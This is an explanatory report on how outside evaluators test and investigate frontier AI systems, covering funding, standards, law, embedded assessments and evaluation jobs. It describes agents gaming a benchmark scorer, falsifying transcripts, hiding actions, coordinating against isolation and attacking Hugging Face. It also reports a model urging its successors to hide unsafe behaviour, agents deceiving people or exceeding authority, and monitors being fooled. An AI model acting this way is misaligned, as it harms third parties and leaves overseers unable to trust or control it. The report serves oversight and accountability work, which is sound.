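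METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of that number. Anthropic employees had estimated in informal polls that the company's latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because the staff had put little effort into their answers.

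METR's range includes values on both sides of Anthropic's threshold, so it doesn't show whether the company has crossed it. METR also acknowledged that progress from 2023 to 2025, the starting point for the comparison, may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra nevertheless thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold, based on her own reading of the report and of Anthropic's policy.

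In this investigation, access to unreleased models led METR to a higher figure than the 1.7-times speed-up in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprinted his statement that the material was commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up their own research.

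His second reason is serious, because a report about the danger of faster AI development shouldn't speed it up. But redaction means the public has to trust METR's judgement, which METR itself regrets. One remedy would be to let a second group of experts read the unredacted version and publish whether they agree. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the August risk report, but hadn't done so when Zvi wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*.

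### Who pays the evaluator

Outside evaluators rely on four main kinds of support, and each could influence their findings.

| Support | Example | Case against it | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations | METR's main income | Donors who worry about AI may prefer alarming findings | The companies under evaluation have no control over the money |
| Fees from the developer | Apollo Research's usual arrangement | An evaluator who wants the next contract may be lenient | Fees don't depend on the result, and other industries pay for their own assessments |
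| Free use of models | Provided to METR by several developers | The developer can withdraw it | Evaluators can disclose it, and large tests might otherwise be unaffordable |
| Public contracts | METR's work for the European AI Office | The evaluator may adopt the government's priorities | The government isn't selling the model |

METR accepts no money from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. It considers independent funding crucial to its freedom to choose its research and to the accuracy of its results. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that evaluation should become a mature industry in which evaluators receive a fair market price. Apollo refuses other grants and investments from the companies it evaluates, and excludes anyone with a financial interest in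 a company from work on that company's models.

SecureBio decides case by case whether to ask a company to cover its costs or to take nothing, and it discloses the arrangement in its public reports. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, as money or free model use, though some decline it. OpenAI says that payment never depends on the result.

A rule against result-dependent payment stops a company from buying a favourable report, but the company can still hire a more lenient evaluator next time. Evaluators know this, and they have only a few large developers to work for. Funding evaluators through donations avoids the problem of repeat business but can create a different bias, since an organisation that raises money to study catastrophic risks might struggle to raise as much if it kept finding that the risks were small.

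An evaluator that refuses fees still depends on developers for access, and this dependence is harder to solve than dependence on money. METR has acknowledged that its free use of models and its access to unreleased ones give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Even if METR paid full price for every test, it would still need a developer's permission to evaluate an unreleased model, and a developer that disliked its findings could choose not to invite it back.

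Personal ties also complicate independent evaluation. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that people directly involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, so their careers have probably crossed with those of the people they assess. Disclosing such ties, and keeping people with the closest ones off the relevant evaluation, is more practical than banning them all, which would exclude many of the people able to do the work.

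### Standards written by evaluators

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. SecureBio, which helped to write it, explains how it meets the standard in five areas:

- **Access and resources.** Evaluators need suitable versions of the model and enough time. SecureBio discloses the versions it had and says so if its access was inadequate.
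- **Conflicts of interest.** SecureBio lets no developer control its organisation or finances, and discloses its funding and any other conflict.
- **Control of the analysis.** SecureBio chooses its own methods, interprets the results and writes its public report.
- **Open methods and results.** SecureBio describes its tests, tools and settings in enough detail for readers to interpret the scores.
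- **Sensitive information.** SecureBio withholds dangerous details and trade secrets, and says whether the omissions affect its conclusions. Developers can't remove results merely because they are unfavourable.

AEF-1 is better at exposing poor evaluation conditions than at preventing them. SecureBio evaluated Astra with only a fifth of the recommended time and disclosed the shortfall. Readers could therefore give the results less weight, but OpenAI still released the model without a full assessment. SecureBio could have refused, but OpenAI might then have released Astra without any assessment from SecureBio. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

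Outsiders also struggle to check whether evaluators have the control that the standard calls for. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied AEF-1 to 12 evaluation projects and judged their independence from outward signs, because the contract terms were secret. Developers could largely solve this by publishing their standard contract terms in full, without revealing anything about a model.

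Another problem is that developers' reports often leave out what readers need to interpret a result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from METR, SecureBio and elsewhere, sets out what a developer should report about its chemical and biological benchmarks. Readers should be able to find out what each test measures, how the company ran it and how the result influenced its decisions.

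*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with STREAM and found seven criteria that none of them met. None included an example question, so readers couldn't judge whether a test was relevant to making a weapon. None fully described the elicitation, so a low score might have reflected weak elicitation. And none stated exactly what result would have proved the company's conclusion wrong. The last omission is the most serious, because a company that hasn't specified such a result can interpret almost any score as reassuring.

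The two standards work best together. A developer could follow STREAM perfectly when describing tests it ran badly, and an independent evaluator could meet every condition in AEF-1 but have its work described in only one vague sentence in the system card. In May 2026, OpenAI advised that reports include many of the same details, along with the budget, the harness and the checks for cheating. Those details matter more now that models work through long tasks with tools.

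### What the law asks for

The European Union has the most developed rules. Its AI Act recommends, but doesn't require, that large developers use outside evaluators, according to NPR. The accompanying Code of Practice, which explains how developers can show that they comply with the Act, goes further. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks, unless they can show that a model is as safe as one already assessed or they can't find suitable evaluators. They must also document these evaluations in their reports to regulators, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

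The second exception could matter a great deal because so few organisations do this work. Its effect also depends on who counts as qualified and independent, so the European Commission has consulted experts on both requirements. If the requirements are too strict, companies may truthfully say that no suitable evaluator is available, but if they are too loose, a company could satisfy the Code with an evaluator that lacks the skill or freedom to find serious problems.

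The Commission can also evaluate models itself. The Future of Life Institute (2026) analysed draft rules that would entitle the Commission to a model's weights, the systems that run it and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. Private evaluators have to negotiate for such access. The Act itself mentions only access through an API, the interface through which software uses a model, and "further appropriate technical means", including source code.

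American legislators have tried several approaches. As introduced in 2025, California's AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol in a public state registry, through which anyone could report misconduct. SB 813 was introduced in California the same year. In its original form, the state would approve private bodies to certify developers, and certification would give a developer some protection against lawsuits over harm from its models. Illinois legislators have considered outside checks in SB 315, and members of Congress have proposed the FRONTIER Act.

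A law that requires audits doesn't necessarily require outsiders to test models, so a company could pass a yearly audit and still release three new models that nobody outside had examined. A registry can make bad auditors easier to identify, but it doesn't give auditors more time. If a law required only that some outsider evaluate the model, a developer could still choose whoever was willing to do it in four days. Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Minimum periods of access would have helped SecureBio with Astra, and a right to report to a regulator without the developer's approval would remove the veto that METR described.

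## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Outside evaluators used to do most of their testing on a finished model shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that this is no longer enough. A developer's staff may use a model long before the public does, and in that time a misaligned model could do serious damage, for example by tampering with its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to warning signs. Evaluators can't check these procedures by questioning the model. A model that recognises a pre-release test may also behave better in the test than elsewhere.

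OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face mainly to a research prototype that the company never intended to release, so no pre-release evaluation would have covered it.

Worrying behaviour can also develop during training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave notes advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. If later training suppresses such behaviour without removing its cause, an evaluator who sees only the final checkpoint may find nothing wrong. Apollo Research therefore wants outsiders to assess training runs too, including earlier checkpoints, the tasks and rewards used, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

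Most of this evidence stays inside the company, so outsiders need to work there as embedded evaluators, with access to its internal systems or staff.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR led the first large assessment of AI agents inside several companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, got the company's approval for any confidential details METR wanted to disclose, and then wrote the public report.

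METR asked whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity.

METR judged the agents' means using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. In a benchmark called MirrorCode, for instance, they recreated complex programs without seeing the original code. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary, all of which an agent would need to stay hidden from people looking for it.

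To assess motive, METR collected incidents from system cards, the companies' private disclosures and its own tests. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. It put little weight on propensity benchmarks and staged demonstrations of misbehaviour.

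The evidence on opportunity was mixed. The most capable models still had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so a monitor that read this reasoning had a good chance of spotting a harmful plan. The companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic found weaknesses in its monitoring, though METR thought current models would find them very hard to exploit.

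METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

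The evidence of motive is the hardest to interpret. Cheating to finish a task shows that an agent will break rules, but not that it aims to escape human control. METR's conclusion doesn't require such an aim, because an agent might start a rogue deployment just to get a difficult job done.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on METR's earlier agreements, but they could still influence it in other ways. Any company could withdraw before approving the use of its information without METR disclosing the withdrawal, so readers can't tell from the list of participants whether another company started the process and left. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR noted this only when it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions.

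METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to the assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. This may have helped persuade four competitors to take part, but it means the public can't learn which had the weakest monitoring.

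Even so, METR considers this approach much more promising for assessing misalignment than evaluating a single model at its release, because evaluators can repeat it periodically, regardless of what companies are releasing.

### The Hugging Face attack

Less than two months after METR published its report, AI agents at OpenAI began coordinating without authorisation. METR researchers Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra later went into the company with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to find out what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

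On 8 July OpenAI started experiments with ExploitGym, a capture-the-flag benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program. It launched tens of thousands of agents running several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased prototype. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible because the specified flaw gave no way to break into the program.

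Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some noticed that a shared system for installing software also held traces of other agents' activity. One agent started a message board there by creating folders the others could see, and over 50 agents were using it within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. Their reasoning shows that they didn't just submit these answers because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. The agents spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI hadn't set up. Some tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, and others tried to falsify their transcripts or find out how the scorer worked.

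One agent acted as a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. It also appointed recruiters, which persuaded agents with little of their budget left to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. In one kind of experiment, an agent tried to take down its own target program to see whether the system would load a modified version. An agent working alone would have had little reason to try this because it would have lost its only target, but a group could give up a few runs to learn something useful to the other agents.

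This work led to the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. The agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs that would reveal more about the scorer. Early the next day, one of them found that uploading a malicious dataset made Hugging Face's server share unrelated data. By the afternoon another had run its own code on Hugging Face's servers, and the agents began to move through the company's network.

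About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in, although agents recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. The two main reasons they gave were that the research would be useful to the board and that they were inclined to help their "peers".

Investigators need to establish a motive like this because it affects what would prevent another attack. The agents seemed to be trying to understand the scorer more than to steal answers, so protecting the answers better might not have been enough to stop them. Removing the impossible tasks would have removed much of the reason to cheat, but it wouldn't have addressed the willingness of hundreds of agents to join an attack that others had started.

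### How the investigators worked

On 29 July, OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the benchmark itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question.

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but it invited the investigators back twice in August, for a total of six days on site, because they had raised questions about how OpenAI had compiled the data and how complete it was. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and, by their own checks, the vast majority of the relevant communication. The extra visits changed their understanding of the incident. For example, until the third visit they had thought that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a project stage, when it was actually an agent's name.

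Three people worked for six days. To cover everything themselves, each would have had to read about 72 extremely long transcripts and 3,900 messages or files a day. They gave most of the analysis to AI agents instead, using roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt's complaint that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, very hard to understand or missing key details.

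The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for this analysis, which was also one of the models under investigation. A model may be poor at detecting tricks it would use itself, so a model from another developer would have been a useful check. Using one would have meant sending confidential transcripts to a competitor's model or finding a secure way to run one inside OpenAI.

The hardest question to answer was how much the agents had concealed. They had developed a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. An automated search found clear evidence of this in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases it found were small tests, such as making a harmless command return the wrong word. But the search missed several cases that the investigators knew about, and more sophisticated falsification would have been harder to detect.

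Reading a random sample of the roughly 1,200 transcripts that the search had cleared would help only somewhat. If an investigator read 60 and found no falsification, the 95% upper bound on the true rate would still be about 5%, or roughly 60 transcripts. Records that the agents couldn't alter, such as network logs kept on a separate system, would be stronger evidence.

The messages themselves show that the board existed, that agents used it to coordinate and that they attacked Hugging Face. A few mistakes by the AI analysts wouldn't change those findings. The investigators also estimated that about 60% of messages concerned the attack when it was at its height. That estimate is much less certain because it depends on software classifying each message correctly.

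The report also covers only part of the incident. OpenAI said in a conference presentation that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The agreed scope excluded both, along with the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators couldn't query the prototype, so they couldn't run their own experiments on it.

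OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the investigation. The private version of the report included over 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report says so. METR also admits that its concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected its decisions during drafting and redaction.

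### A new kind of investigator

When attackers break into a company, it can hire a security firm to trace what they did. OpenAI brought in one such firm, CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. An investigator of AI behaviour also has to work out why the agents acted as they did and whether they might do it again. The evidence includes thousands of pages of reasoning, which may be incomplete or misleading, and the agents under investigation may be copies of a model that the company is still using.

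The investigator first has to establish which records exist and which are missing. They can then reconstruct what happened, search for similar behaviour elsewhere, and test whether small changes to the task would have led the agents to act differently. They also have to negotiate for more data during the investigation, since they often won't know what to ask for until they have read the first batch.

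To find the cause of an incident, investigators would need to look at how the developer trained the model. According to The Decoder, METR wants them to be able to search the training data for how often similar incidents occurred. For a more thorough investigation, METR suggests removing parts of the training data and studying how this affects the model's behaviour. That would be strong evidence of a cause, but the developer would have to agree to train a model again and pay for it. Investigators could probably do this only on a small scale.

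An investigation at a company's invitation also starts late. The Hugging Face investigators arrived more than two weeks after the attack ended, and OpenAI had chosen the dates they would cover. An evaluator already working inside the company could have asked for records during the incident, or perhaps noticed the message boards in training.

### The September pledges

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to independent embedded evaluators in September 2026. thezvi describes the pledge as giving evaluators employee-level access, and reports that on 12 September OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

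Anthropic chose Faculty, part of Accenture. A large consulting firm can supply more people than a small nonprofit, and its staff may have more experience checking whether a company follows its own procedures. However, consulting firms often help clients adopt AI products, so they can have a commercial interest in the success of the developers they assess.

OpenAI began by publishing four areas that it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, notes that the principles give the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is standard for security flaws, since publishing a flaw before it is fixed would help attackers. The delay is harder to justify for a finding about the company's conduct, such as staff ignoring an alert, because it then protects the company's reputation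 more than it protects the public.

On 29 September both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the industry's voluntary pledge on outside auditors and evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying it agreed to independent assessment of its safety controls. This commitment is weaker than Altman's, because a company could satisfy it by letting outsiders examine a few controls for a few weeks, without giving them anything like an employee's access.

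### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model as it works). The terms of their work differ widely. In the METR column, "reinforcement learning" is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers or actions.

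| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do models try to undermine their own or their successors' controls, and would anyone notice? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its tests miss? | How good are OpenAI's own alignment evaluations? | Can researchers find and fix problems in training by studying a model's internal workings? |
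| Team | Six people | METR staff | Staff approved by OpenAI | Interpretability researchers |
| Length | Four months | One training run in the first phase | Six weeks from early December, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Continuing collaboration |
| Access | Selected models, checkpoints, code, training data and monitoring records | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected evaluations and safety documents | Internal models and systems |
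| Staff interviews | Employees authorised by OpenAI | None listed | Selected researchers | None listed |
| Publication | Two reports, subject to redaction | Findings, subject to redaction | One report, subject to redaction, with no results from internal-only models | Findings as the work progresses |

Apollo Research's agreement is the most detailed. Its assessors will examine four claims: that training didn't encourage models to undermine their controls, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises the organisation's right to explain the work's conditions and limitations publicly.

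OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The rules on conversations with staff are stricter. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee's account of a problem might therefore never appear in the report, but Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI refused to confirm some of what its staff said.

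Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains unusually clearly how disputes would be handled. If OpenAI refuses a request for access or demands an unreasonable redaction, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also report which requests OpenAI approved and declined. Transluce is taking no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

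Under the agreement, Transluce can't publish results from models that OpenAI uses only internally. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was one of these. If Transluce found that a similar prototype was evading OpenAI's alignment evaluations, it could tell the board committee, which will receive the full report, but not the public. This restriction weakens one of the main arguments for embedding evaluators.

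METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI has chosen. But OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than METR's proposal, published in October, for a broad survey of misalignment. According to Mother Jones, METR had said that assessors should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of the company's monitoring, but hadn't settled its scope when OpenAI made the announcement.

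OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's work, which makes the arrangement closer to technical help than to an outside assessment. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which might still want to buy it.

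### Is this employee-like access?

The agreements disappointed many safety researchers. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four could read Slack, the messaging system OpenAI's staff use. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

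These restrictions limit what an assessor can discover. In an interview, an employee answers the questions the assessor thought to ask, and may remember events in a way that suits them or the company. Slack messages record what people said at the time, including doubts they later dropped. An assessor who can't read those messages or speak freely to staff may never find out which questions to ask.

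OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It has also said that it has to balance access against security and confidentiality. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors had "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and request a formal statement about something they have learned informally.

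There are reasonable arguments for starting with a limited programme. Internal messages contain trade secrets and personal information, and an outsider with unrestricted access would be a tempting target for spies. The assessors are also getting evidence that outsiders have rarely seen, such as checkpoints and transcripts from a large training run. But Altman promised employee-like access, and the assessors' agreements don't provide it. Transluce, one of the signatories, has said its access is not comparable to an employee's.

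As thezvi points out, none of the programme's four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. An assessor could do this by, for example, comparing records of how long staff took to respond to serious alerts with the company's one-hour target.

The government may get some of this evidence through lawsuits. In the week of the announcement, California sued OpenAI over what its attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro. Unlike an invited assessor, a state that sues a company can ask the court to order the company to hand over records. But a lawsuit is slow, and its purpose is to establish whether OpenAI broke the law, not whether its next model is safe.

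### The three dismissed researchers

Some of the strongest criticism came from three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed. Around the start of October, OpenAI said they had violated its rules on handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face investigation, and the alleged violation concerned information shared during an outside collaboration on safety.

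One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they had to when Altman had already promised much more, and nobody had a good answer.

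The timing has led some people to suspect that OpenAI punished the three for being too open with outsiders. But they may have broken a legitimate rule, since even a company that welcomes outside assessors has to control who sees its most sensitive information. The public accounts don't show which is true. The researchers' criticism of the November agreements doesn't depend on the answer, because anyone can compare the published terms with Altman's promise.

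The dismissals may still make embedded assessments less effective. Employees now know that OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on an outside collaboration, so they may be afraid to tell an assessor about a problem even when the rules allow it. OpenAI could reduce this fear by telling staff in writing what they may share with assessors and promising not to punish anyone who shares it in good faith.

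### Apollo's complaint

By early December, less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo was publicly disputing its access. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said that OpenAI had taken the scope of the whole assessment to be part of one model's training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. He said that assessors had the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, as well as transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence the decision publicly during talks.

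Neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so it is hard to tell how much they disagree. Both accounts could be accurate, because the largest run may contain an enormous amount of evidence and still be only one part of one model's training.

Records from one training run wouldn't cover everything Apollo agreed to assess. They could help show whether that run rewarded models for undermining their controls. They couldn't rule out that a model had attempted this during internal use, because staff use models after training, in different circumstances and with different tools. They would also be weak evidence about other runs, which may use different tasks and rewards.

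EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers warned Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. Apollo's agreement allows for this, since each report will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess. If one of those questions is whether models have tried to undermine their controls inside OpenAI, the company shouldn't present the rest of the report as evidence that they haven't.

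## Skills, hiring and pay

In August 2026 METR was advertising a job, *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, that mainly involved investigating incidents inside AI companies. Investigators would work at a developer for up to several weeks at a time, probably with one to four colleagues, and would practise, build tools and write up results between visits. METR wanted someone who had already investigated severe security incidents from start to finish, who understood how developers train and deploy AI models, and whose written findings would stand up to scrutiny. Few people probably have all of this experience, because until recently hardly any job required it.

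Most of the other posts need a more common combination of skills. Employers differ in how strictly they require them. METR usually separates required skills from "nice to haves". Anthropic lists what would make someone a good fit, then what strong candidates may also have. OpenAI gives a single list of what would help a person thrive in the job and sets no formal requirements.

| Job | Employer and date | What the employer asks for | Welcome but not expected |
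|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modeller | OpenAI, July 2026 | Deep experience of threat modelling, risk analysis or adversarial thinking; a strong grasp of alignment research; knowledge of how evaluations work | No separate list |
| Evaluation engineer | Anthropic, 2025 | Extensive Python; software that runs many tasks at once; skill at writing prompts and testing models systematically | Experience of dangerous-capability evaluations or of building tools for developers; a side interest in security |
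| Evaluation engineer | METR, August 2026 | Strong software engineering; speed; close attention to detail | Research judgement; good writing; project management; dealing with outsiders |
| Research scientist | METR, June 2026 | Experience of carrying out advanced machine-learning research; ability to lead large software projects | No separate list |
| Cyber specialist | Anthropic, 2026 | Deep expertise in security; research with AI agents; strong Python; discretion | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities; success in hacking competitions; work with policymakers |
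| Threat investigator | OpenAI, September 2026 | Experience in threat intelligence, incident response or offensive security; scripting; clear writing; use of AI in investigations | No separate list |
| Embedded investigator | METR, August 2026 | Experience of severe security incidents; fluency with cloud systems; understanding of how developers train models | Research on misbehaving agents or the inner workings of models; a background in accident, police or intelligence investigations |

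Biologists need experience that is hard to gain on the job. Anthropic, for example, wanted biologists joining its Safeguards organisation to have already worked with dangerous pathogens.

None of the employers in the table asked for a doctorate. Anthropic wanted a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, and told applicants for the 2025 engineering post that they needed neither a background in machine-learning research nor expertise in any particular risk. The engineers would be working with specialists who already understood biology or hacking, but Anthropic still expected them to have a lot of software experience. Similarly, METR asks its infrastructure engineer for at least eight years' work with cloud systems, but treats familiarity with "the wacky world of AI safety" as a bonus.

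For its 2026 Frontier Red Team posts, Anthropic wants both the cyber specialist and the engineer who studies autonomy to have already worked with AI agents, a stricter requirement than in 2025. The jobs are different from the 2025 one, so the change doesn't prove that standards have risen, but engineers without that experience now have fewer posts to apply for.

Job titles are a poor guide to the work. METR merged its applications for research engineers, research scientists and team leaders into one post, and said it was mainly hiring people to build and run evaluations. According to METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, people who lead research must also be able to assess other people's research on a range of problems, notice early when it is going wrong, and know "when to push for rigor and when to ship".

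### What the skills look like in practice

Almost all of these jobs involve some programming, usually in Python, and increasingly involve running large numbers of AI agents. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* (2024) describes Newton Cheng, who led cyber testing on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, launching a thousand copies of a model with a click, each instructed to hack into a simulated target. If each attempt took ten minutes, running them one after another would take almost a week, so engineers write software that runs them in parallel in separate environments. The software also has to distinguish model failures from computer crashes.

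One of Cheng's copies reported, "Our approach worked perfectly." An evaluator can't accept that as a result, because it is only the model's description of its own work. They would read the transcript to see which commands the model ran and whether the stolen data came from the target. The model might have invented the data or found it in a file an engineer left in the environment by mistake.

Investigators can't read every transcript from a large incident. METR expects its investigators to handle tens of thousands of actions and to build AI tools that sort transcripts, group similar behaviour and flag possible deception. Investigators still have to read enough of the original transcripts to notice when the tools are wrong.

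Experimental design often means choosing the comparison that would answer the question. Suppose a team gives a new model a tool for analysing software, and the model solves 24 of 40 hacking tasks. The previous model solved 12 without the tool. These two results don't show how much of the improvement came from the new model and how much from the tool, so a careful researcher would test both models with and without the tool. The results below are invented.

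| Tasks solved out of 40 | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Previous model | 12 | 20 |
| New model | 15 | 24 |

The tool adds eight or nine tasks, while the new model adds only three or four, too few to distinguish from chance. The important finding for safety is that the previous model, which people may already be using, is much more capable than the team thought.

Adversarial thinking means looking for ways a determined opponent would defeat a protection. A METR researcher spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring by acting as a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR points out that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Current models have to write out much of their planning, so the researcher had to recognise that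 planning unmonitored was an advantage a model wouldn't have, as well as find the weaknesses. In October 2026 METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks.

Evaluators also need to match the confidence of their writing to the evidence. If a model fails a task 30 times, an evaluator could write that it failed all 30 attempts with a particular harness and budget, and give an upper bound on its true success rate, but shouldn't write that it "cannot" do the task. A company's leaders may need those details to decide whether an attacker with more time would succeed. At METR, the same person may have to explain a result to a regulator and then to readers on social media, where caveats are easily lost.

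Evaluators have to be discreet in conversation as well as in formal reports. They may know about an unreleased model, a working attack on its safeguards or the contents of a private test, and they can't mention any of these to friends in the industry. This can make it harder to change jobs, because they may not be able to show another employer their most impressive work.

### Selection at METR

METR tries to see applicants do the work before it hires them. According to METR's *Careers*, the process usually includes some or all of the following:

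- a code screen, which tests programming
- one or more take-home work tests
- technical interviews or assessments
- interviews about how the applicant behaves at work
- an in-person trial, typically of about two days

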